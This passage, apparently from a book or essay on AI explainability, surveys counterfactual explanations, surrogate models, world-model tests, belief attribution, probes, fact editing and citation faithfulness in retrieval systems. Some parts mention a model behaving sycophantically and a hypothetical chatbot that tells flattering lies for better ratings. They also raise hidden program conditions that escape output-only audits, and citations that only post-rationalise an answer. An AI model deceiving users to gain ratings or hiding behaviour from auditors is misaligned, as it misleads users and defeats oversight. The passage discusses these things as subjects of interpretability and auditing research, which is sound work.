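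Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far values typically lie from the median. This removes the dependence on units but makes the explanation depend on the other applicants. If the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the distance is 0.5 for the raise and 1 for the missed payment, so the raise is closer. If other applicants' incomes are more alike, with a MAD of €4,000, the distance for the raise is 1.25 and the missed payment is closer. If more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero.

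Squaring the changes before adding them favours several small changes over one large one. With income in units of €10,000, the closest alternative is an income of about €31,540 and 0.77 missed payments, which is impossible because the number of missed payments must be whole.

Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student with a GPA of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 had an above-average prediction, and the answer varied with the distance measure:

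| Distance measure | GPA needed | Exam score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each variable's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A negative GPA is impossible. The search also proposed fractional and negative values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data.

With the third measure, a black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This shows that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

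They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. The applicant may be able to earn more, but she can't undo a missed payment. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a loan, but less reassuring for someone who suspects discrimination, because a lender that chooses which counterfactuals to report can leave out those that suggest it.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

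A counterfactual describes one alternative. To see how an output depends on many features at once, people can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the system's behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single input:

1. Make many altered versions of the input. For a text, this means deleting words at random.
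2. Run the system on each version and record the output.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
4. Find the linear model, with a limited number of features, that makes the weighted sum of squared differences between its outputs and the system's as small as possible.

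Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen before. But for one post, the surrogate gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers found that the program had learned this quirk of its data without examining its internal workings.

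A local surrogate for the loan network can be correct near one applicant and wrong near another. Suppose an outsider can see the sum that the network compares with 44. In a surrogate fitted near the refused applicant, each extra €10,000 adds 2 and each missed payment subtracts 3, just as in the lender's formula. In one fitted near the applicant with an income of €240,000 and 20 missed payments, each missed payment adds 1, because unit B has stopped at zero. Both surrogates are correct near the applicants they were fitted to.

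Suppose another person has the same high income and 16 missed payments. If we fit a straight line to the network's sums for 12 to 20 missed payments, weighting them all equally, the line falls by 1 for each missed payment. That slope is wrong everywhere, because each missed payment subtracts 3 from the sum up to the sixteenth and adds 1 after that.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if a system's behaviour is far from linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and telling the user the result. Wachter and colleagues think most people would still struggle to use such explanations, because a surrogate has to trade accuracy against simplicity and the range of inputs it covers.

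### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole approach. If a surrogate matched the black box everywhere, people could use the surrogate instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and someone reading an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that surrogates tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where people would most want an explanation.

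Rudin also points out that a surrogate can match a system's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions. Their model depended on race, and they alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. She would call a model like ProPublica's a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

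Her solution is to use models that people can understand instead of black boxes. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. It is hard to see what a court gains from a black box in that case. Her argument is weaker for tasks such as Go or general conversation, where nobody has found a simple model that performs as well. People can't escape the dilemma there by replacing the system, so they have to decide whether an imperfect surrogate is better than none.

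In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) describe simplified models as useful for teaching professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might fail. They cite the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. The lender's formula is a useful approximation of the network in this sense, at least for staff who know its limits.

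*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) develops this idea using constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory need only be right about what people can observe. It proposes that researchers record a system's observed behaviour, build a surrogate model consistent with that record, and maintain both for as long as the system is in use. The demonstration used a small network that sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes and was right 64% of the time, so it provides little evidence about how the method would work for a large model.

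Afroogh and colleagues argue that the dilemma is a paradox, because an incomplete surrogate needs another model to explain its relation to the original, that model needs another, and so on without end. This does not follow, because a lender can count how often a surrogate agrees with the original program, and list the cases where they differ, without building a third model.

The appeal to usefulness is a good answer to Rudin's point about the 10%, provided people know roughly where the surrogate fails, but it doesn't answer her point about COMPAS. If a defendant wants to know whether a program used race, a surrogate could predict all the program's outputs and still give the wrong answer.

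### Does a model trained on taxi routes have a street map?

A system's behaviour can also be evidence about its knowledge structure, meaning the facts and relations it draws on. If the system uses a particular structure, its answers should be related in the ways that structure implies.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with routes through Manhattan. They built a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and took starting points and destinations from taxi ride records. They trained language models on sequences that gave a start, a destination and the directions between them, such as "east" or "north". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes calculated with altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

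Between 96% and 99% of the routes the three models generated were valid, and 97% of those from the first model were the shortest possible. These results suggest that the models had learned the city's layout, but a program can usually make legal moves with very little information. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

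They therefore tested longer continuations. The compression test checked whether a model treated two routes alike when they reached the same corner on the way to the same destination, since exactly the same directions can follow both. The distinction test checked whether a model identified the directions that are possible after one route but not after another that ends at a different corner.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Passed compression test | Recognised distinguishing directions |
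|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the strange streets.

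The weakness mattered when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by sometimes replacing a model's next turn with a random legal one. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map. That conclusion was too strong, at least for the random-walk model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a study of the model's internal workings found a "highly faithful internal map" of the intersections and the streets connecting them. The researchers then intervened on the map and established that the model uses it to navigate.

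The failures in the behavioural tests showed that the random-walk model doesn't consistently apply a correct map, but they didn't show that it lacks one. A model may represent the streets correctly and still make mistakes when choosing a turn. The reanalysis covered only the random-walk model, and the two models trained on shortest routes did much worse in the tests.

### Does a model trained on orbits know about gravity?

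Using a different kind of test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined a model that predicts the orbits of planets. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between each planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

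Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then gave the model small amounts of data from new tasks and looked at how it generalised, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two situations alike if their masses, relative positions and relative velocities are alike. Across 100 such tasks, the model often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

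The researchers also trained the model further to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the equation that best described the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different equations. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on the distance between the bodies. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

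Behaviour can also suggest what a model has learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on moves from the board game Othello and then asked them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models seemed to keep track of little more of the board than they needed to choose a legal move.

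The orbit results are good evidence that this model did not have Newton's law in a form it could readily use for new tasks. They are weaker evidence about how it predicted orbits, because the further training changed the model. They also don't show that models of this type can't learn about forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the original model and found a likely reason for its failure. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the model had learned only roughly which bins were next to each other. Without accurate positions, it could not reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

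When Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Both versions predict orbits, so someone who saw only ordinary predictions could not easily tell whether a model was continuing a curve or calculating a force.

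### From a black box to a "behavioral box"

Afroogh and colleagues propose treating a black-box system as a "behavioral box", which is transparent in that people can observe and verify its outputs. They would no longer try to explain the system to its users. Experts in the relevant field would instead test its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify it for particular uses and keep records of its accuracy. Other people would rely on the system because they trust those experts.

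Afroogh and colleagues compare this to taking medicine. Doctors prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests had shown that it was effective. They would still have developers study the insides of models for debugging and research, but they object to presenting the results of unfaithful methods to users as the reasons for a decision.

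The proposal replaces the question of why a system gave an output with the question of whether people should rely on the system. The second question is often more useful to a doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic program. The proposal does very little for the refused applicant, because she cannot learn from a certificate that the lender's program is usually right what to change or whether her own refusal was a mistake.

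Certification also depends on which tests the experts choose. The shortest-route taxi model would have passed a test on ordinary routes, where 99% of its routes were valid. Experts who only repeated that test would have become increasingly confident in a model that fails when a driver misses a turn, a weakness they could have found by testing detours.

### A lookup table with the same answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that conducts typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether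 behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. Nobody could build a table that large, but his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

The lender's table is a small machine of this kind. It has all the same counterfactuals as the program that contains the formula, and a surrogate fitted to either one's decisions fits the other's equally well. An expert who verified their outputs would have to give both the same certificate.

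*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models and adds that evidence about a model's internal states can distinguish between hypotheses that involve different computations.

For some purposes the difference does not matter. The applicant needs to earn €35,000 whichever program the lender uses. If the table covers incomes up to €300,000 in whole thousands and up to ten missed payments, it has 301 × 11 = 3,311 cells, and an auditor could check them all. People also do not need to know the mechanism when they can check each output before acting on it, as a driver can by looking to see whether the street ahead exists.

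The difference matters when nobody has tried all the inputs. Suppose a clerk mistyped one cell of the table. An auditor who tested 100 of the 3,311 possible applications at random would have about a 3% chance of finding the error. If a programmer had instead mistyped the penalty in the formula as 2 rather than 3, 275 of the decisions would be wrong, and the 100 tests would almost certainly include at least one of them. So finding no errors in 100 tests is much better evidence that a program is correct if the auditor knows it uses a formula rather than a table, where one cell can be wrong even if the others are right.

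The formula and the table can also give different results for inputs the table does not list. An applicant with one missed payment and an income of €34,600 scores 3.92 by the formula, so the lender should refuse her. The table has no row for her income, and if its program rounds to the nearest thousand, it uses the row for €35,000 and approves the loan. The outputs reveal this difference only if somebody tests such an income.

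A chatbot's users can type more different messages than anyone could ever test, so its developers can test only a sample. That sample can't rule out an exception that depends on something they didn't vary. For example, a lender's program could apply the formula correctly to every application until the end of the year and then start refusing everyone born in March. An auditor who tested only its outputs in December would find nothing wrong, but one who read the code could find the condition before anyone was refused.

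## Explaining a neural network by what it knows and believes

People explain one another's actions by citing desires and beliefs, without testing every possible response or looking inside anyone's head. For example, they might say that a driver turned left because she wanted to reach the station and believed it was on the left. Philosophers call these desires and beliefs propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude (such as wanting or believing) to a proposition (such as that the station is on the left).

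A similar explanation of a chatbot would describe its knowledge and goals. Anyone who said that MYCIN knew something could point to a rule in its knowledge base. A neural network has no written rules, so someone who says that it knows the capital of Texas has to explain what makes this true.

### Knowledge in no particular form

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a way to describe what a system knows without specifying how it stores that knowledge. Engineers already described computers at several levels, such as circuits, logic gates and programs. Newell added a knowledge level above the program. At this level a system is an agent with goals, knowledge and possible actions, and one law governs its behaviour: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

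Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that this law yields the agent's behaviour. Having knowledge takes both stored information and processes that draw conclusions from it, so he did not think a stored list could be the knowledge itself. For example, a player looking at a chess position can work out endless facts about it, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, or could do so if a bishop moved.

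At the knowledge level, the lender's three programs are alike. Each knows the applicant's income, her missed payments and the lender's policy, and aims to apply that policy, so each refuses her application. An observer can predict the refusal without knowing whether the program contains a formula, a table or a network.

Newell admitted that such predictions often fail, and called the knowledge level radically incomplete. His example was a story in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman she sees as a rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door, but a full account of her knowledge and goals would not show which one she chose. The knowledge level also leaves out mistakes. At that level, we would predict that someone who knows arithmetic will add a column of numbers correctly,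 and only a description of how they add can explain why they forgot to carry.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar method in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes the thing will work as its designers intended. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his view that some computers "undeniably" are intentional systems. The intentional stance is the most efficient way for people to predict these computers, whether or not the computers really have beliefs.

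### Which facts settle what a system believes?

Philosophers have also asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs from scratch, a problem they call radical interpretation. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter meets a speaker whose language they don't know. The interpreter's evidence, as Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, is which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. For instance, the speaker may regularly hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

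A person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Davidson therefore argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. The interpreter starts with a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is rational and has beliefs much like other people's.

More than one interpretation may fit what a speaker says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may believe that emeralds are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may use the word as other people do and falsely believe that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that either interpretation is acceptable if the interpreter applies it consistently.

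The philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter much more information in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what each particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history, and how some of these facts depend on others. The task is to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes something, and did not intend the task as a practical procedure.

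The procedure is closer to practical for a neural network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) points out that researchers can know almost everything about the computation a network performs, including its weights and activations. He proposes inferring the network's propositional attitudes from these facts and relevant facts about its environment.

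The old dispute about looking inside a system also applies to attributing beliefs. If one chatbot calculates its replies and another looks up the same replies in an enormous table, as Block's machine did, an interpreter who relies only on behaviour has to attribute the same beliefs to both. An interpreter who uses all the physical facts could attribute beliefs only to the chatbot that calculates.

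But Lewis allows more evidence than his six principles use. Under two of them, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and he should believe roughly what other people would have believed with his evidence and training. The other four concern his language, and one is that he should normally be disposed to say what he believes. The principles refer to Karl's behaviour and past, but not to any part of his brain. So an interpreter who knows that a chatbot looks up its replies still needs a reason to think this counts against its having beliefs.

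Theories of mental content offer reasons to say that an internal state represents something. Chalmers sorts their main ideas into two groups, information and use. According to theories based on information, an internal state represents cats if it is normally active when cats are present. According to theories based on use, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats, such as talking about them. Few philosophers think either idea is enough on its own, but both give researchers something to look for inside a network.

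### What a log of thoughts would contain

Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for the search for a system's attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. He argues that finding out which concepts are active is not enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active in a language model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because the system's attitude to it also matters. A lender's model might represent that members of some group are often refused loans. If this is a belief, the model may only have learned a fact about lending, but if it is a goal, the model is aiming for those refusals, which is a serious problem for the lender.

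The long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes as they change. Chalmers gives a very simple log for a chess program, with four entries:

- a goal of winning the game
- a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that a particular queen move will win
- a goal of making that move
- the move.

No log could contain all of a system's attitudes, since anything that believes one proposition arguably also believes endless others of the form "this or that". Researchers could instead log only the active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. In a neural network, the activations would encode active attitudes, while the weights would encode inactive knowledge, such as the capital of France when nobody has mentioned France.

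Chalmers suggests extending the log in two ways. Reason logging would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it, and mechanism logging would identify the internal mechanisms responsible for it. The refused applicant would need at least reason logging. A plain log could show that the lender's program judged that she had missed a payment and then refused her, and both entries would be true even if the program had refused her for being born in March. In that case, a reason log that linked the missed payment to the refusal would be false, and a mechanism log could help an auditor discover the error.

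The proposal doesn't assume that networks have minds. Chalmers is willing to describe even a thermostat as representing a temperature of 60 degrees and having a goal of 70 degrees, and he calls these "generalized" propositional attitudes. But he finds that no existing method could produce a full log, for a network or anything else.

| Method | What it could contribute to a log | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
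| Causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation | Where a network processes a particular fact | Researchers must choose each fact in advance, and it has not been extended to goals |
| Probes, which read information from activations | Whether a network represents a chosen proposition | Researchers must know when the proposition is true, and it is unclear how to find goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | The list mostly contains concepts, without showing how they combine |
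| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals and probabilities | The sentences may be unfaithful, and they leave much out |

Sparse autoencoders let researchers find features without deciding beforehand what to look for. However, a feature may not be a concept. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

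To get from concepts to propositions, researchers also need to know which concepts belong together. In 2024, Feng and colleagues made some progress with a method that first finds the names and countries mentioned in a short text. It then uses a pattern that connected items share in the model's activations to work out who lives where, for example that Greg lives in Italy. The method still works only for the kinds of fact that the researchers have prepared for.

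### From probes to beliefs

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model that plays Othello represents that there is a black disc on square e4. They record its activations, h, in many positions and note whether there is a black disc on e4 in each. In the simplest version, they then choose weights w and a constant b so that

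p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the disc is there and close to 0 when it isn't. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe also works in new positions, the activations carry the information.

But the network may not use the information in the form that the probe reads, just as the loan network does not use the direction that gives the number of missed payments. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built probes for an Othello model in 2023, therefore also changed the model's activations. When they replaced a pattern for a black disc with one for a white disc, the model made moves that suited the altered board better.

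This is good evidence that the model represents the board, but a belief may require more. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state is generally correct on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together. If "it is raining" gets a probability of 0.8, "it is not raining" should get 0.2.
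- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the state when it produces its outputs.

A probe can be accurate on its training sentences because it detects something other than belief. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on simple true and false statements did badly on the negations of such statements. A probe can also be coherent without measuring belief. If it merely detects the word "not", it could give 0 to every sentence containing the word and 1 to all others. Its readings for a statement and its negation would then add up to 1 whatever the model believed.

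Uniformity would help when researchers don't know the right answer. They could check a probe on geography, where they know the answers, and then use it to find out what the model believes about something they cannot check. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle. They also acknowledge that it departs from some popular definitions of belief, since many philosophers think a belief does not require an internal representation. In Dennett's view, a model could have beliefs about both geography and chess even if researchers found nothing in common between its internal states for the two.

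### Changing one fact

If a network stores a belief in a particular place, researchers should be able to change the belief by editing that place. Meng and colleagues tried this with language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where to edit the model. In the best-known example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers record its activations, then run it again with its representation of "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted so that it no longer produces "Paris". During the corrupted run, they restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. The activations that mattered most, apart from those just before the output, were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

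Their editing method treats a layer's table of weights, W, as a memory that returns a "value" when it receives a "key". The key k* is a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value v* encodes what the model should recall about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another type of language model, gives the example of changing the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president. The method adds a table of adjustments, Δ, chosen so that

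(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*

Suppose a layer receives two numbers and passes them on unchanged as scores for Paris and Rome, and the model answers with the city that scores higher. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is (0, 1), so the model puts each in the right city. An editor then adjusts the layer to subtract the first number from the Paris score and add it to the Rome score, which turns (p, q) into (0, p + q). The Eiffel Tower's result becomes (0, 1), so the model now puts it in Rome, while the Colosseum's result stays the same. But if the Louvre's key is (0.8, 0.6), its result becomes (0, 1.4), so the model puts the Louvre in Rome as well. Real layers have thousands of numbers, which makes it easier to keep subjects apart, and Meng and colleagues chose adjustments that would change the results for other keys as little as possible.

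Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 facts in the model GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, the locations causal tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stored facts and how. Their method was also more precise than ordinary retraining. After retraining, a larger model, GPT-J, gave the requested answer every time but answered nearly 90% of prompts about related subjects incorrectly.

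An edited model could also apply the new fact in other contexts, for example by advising people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. But according to Chalmers, it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Researchers also found signs that such edits affect words more than concepts, since models handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. The edit seems to have changed what the model recalls when it reads the tower's name, but not what it believes about Rome.

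In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where it appeared to be stored. Causal tracing did not help identify the best layer for replacing an old fact with a new one. They argue that a successful edit in a suggested location does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice.

In the loan network, for example, someone who reduced the penalty for a missed payment by editing unit B might conclude that unit B stores the penalty, although editing unit A would have reduced it too.

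*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a case in which the best edits researchers could find at randomly chosen places in a model changed its behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model. The success of a local edit is therefore little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. The edit may work only because that place has enough influence on the output.

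Newer editing methods still assume that early and middle layers are the most important for recalling facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested several of these methods on a small model trained on an artificial set of related facts. Causal tracing pointed to the earlier of the model's two layers, but editing one fact there distorted how the model represented other things and made it worse at recalling and reasoning about them. MYCIN's developers could replace one rule without changing the others, but a network uses the same weights for many facts, and its knowledge also includes the relations between those facts.

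### Does belief talk add anything?

A sceptic may doubt that researchers need to look for beliefs. If a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas, saying that it believes Austin is the capital may just restate that it gives this answer. In principle, its weights and inputs are enough to predict what it will do.

Dennett replies that people who describe only the lower level miss a pattern. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. A picture made of 900 dots takes 900 entries to list. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a rule for the bars plus a list of the exceptions is much shorter.

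He uses the Game of Life, a computer simulation, to show how much effort a good description can save. Every square on a grid is on or off, and one simple rule about neighbouring squares determines what happens next. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of squares to work as a chess computer. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every square hundreds of thousands of times. Asking what a good player would do is much quicker, although the prediction would sometimes be wrong.

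Dennett also argues that such patterns are causal. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there will understand it. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the size of the crowd more than changing the typeface does. Woodward asks for this kind of evidence, about what happens under an intervention.

People can predict some things without describing them in terms of beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that such descriptions are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and saying that it wants the room to be warmer doesn't connect this behavior to anything else.

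Bennett's condition also makes beliefs easier to test. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, this should affect how it completes a sentence about the tower, what it tells travellers, and which towers it names when someone asks about Rome. The edited models passed some of these tests and failed others. A redescription of one answer could not have failed, because it would have made no prediction about the others. The sceptic's objection therefore applies to a belief inferred from a single answer, but not to one that correctly predicts many different answers.

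Chalmers adds that an account of the computation may be too complicated for people to understand and may not give them the system's reasons. He accepts that such an account will often predict the system's behavior better, and thinks both kinds of explanation are useful. But a belief that predicts many of a system's answers may have played no part in a particular one, which is why the Dallas case needed evidence from inside the model.

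Another problem is that two people can find rival patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two people who attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well overall and dismisses their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Lewis was less willing to accept this. He agreed that beliefs could be somewhat indeterminate when no interpretation satisfied all his principles perfectly. But if two different sets of beliefs both satisfied them perfectly, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

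The same problem could arise for two auditors of a chatbot if one thinks it aims to help its users and the other thinks it aims for high ratings from them. Both would predict most of its replies correctly, but they would disagree about what it will do when a flattering lie would earn a better rating. Dennett grants that enough physical detail about Ella could have settled such disagreements in advance, but he thinks this would usually take an unbearable amount of calculation. Auditors with access to the chatbot's weights are in a better position, because they can intervene on its internal states and look for evidence before it tells such a lie.

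## Tracing an answer to documents and training data

Many chatbot users can see the chatbot's sources, though few can examine its internal states. A search assistant, for example, may put a numbered link after each sentence of its answer. Such links are probably how most users now see the knowledge behind a language model's output.

### From a question to a cited answer

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues proposed it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) to combine the facts stored in a model's weights, its "parametric memory", with a separate memory that a program can search.

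Suppose the refused loan applicant asks the lender's chatbot how many points a missed payment costs. A typical system works like this:

1. In advance, a program splits the lender's documents into short passages and indexes them.
2. A retriever scores the passages against her question and picks the best few. A common formula, BM25, rewards words that the question and the passage share, especially rare ones. Other retrievers use a neural network to compare meanings.
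3. The program numbers these passages and puts them in the language model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to cite them.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time: "A missed payment costs three points [2]."
5. The program turns "[2]" into a link to the second passage.

Some systems retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as triples such as "missed payment, deducts, three points". If the program writes the triples into the prompt as text, the remaining steps are the same as for retrieved documents.

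Engineers can log everything up to the third step, including the scores and the exact prompt. In the fourth step, the network processes the passages using weights that also hold what it learned in training, and the log contains only the tokens that come out, including the citation. MYCIN displayed a rule because it had just executed that rule, but a language model produces "[2]" the same way it produces "three", by predicting what comes next.

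### A supporting source and a source the model used

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model may have learned the answer in training, write "Berlin", and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't detect it from the answer, which would look the same if the model had relied on the passage.

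Some systems search for citations only after the model has finished writing. Wallat and colleagues regard these post-hoc explanations as unfaithful by design.

Many citations do not fully support the claims they accompany. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers that three open models gave when answering biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, supported part of it in 47%, and did not support it in 16%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited commercial research tools and found citation accuracy between 31% and 79%.

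Developers can repair an incorrect citation without making it faithful. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each cited passage supports its sentence. If a passage doesn't, the program looks for one that does and moves the citation to it, leaving the sentence unchanged. The reader gets a better source, but the program chose it after the model had written the sentence, so the new citation isn't evidence of where the sentence came from.

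### Planting words in the wrong passage

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions that real users had asked, with five retrieved passages for each. They then copied a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. A phrase with no facts around it should not attract a citation, but it often did:

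- When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases.
- When it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the figure was 57%.
- When the model had previously cited the passage for something else, it was 55%.

Wallat and colleagues concluded that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. However, their test was designed to induce unfaithful citations, and the 57% measures how often it succeeded. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful may be very different.

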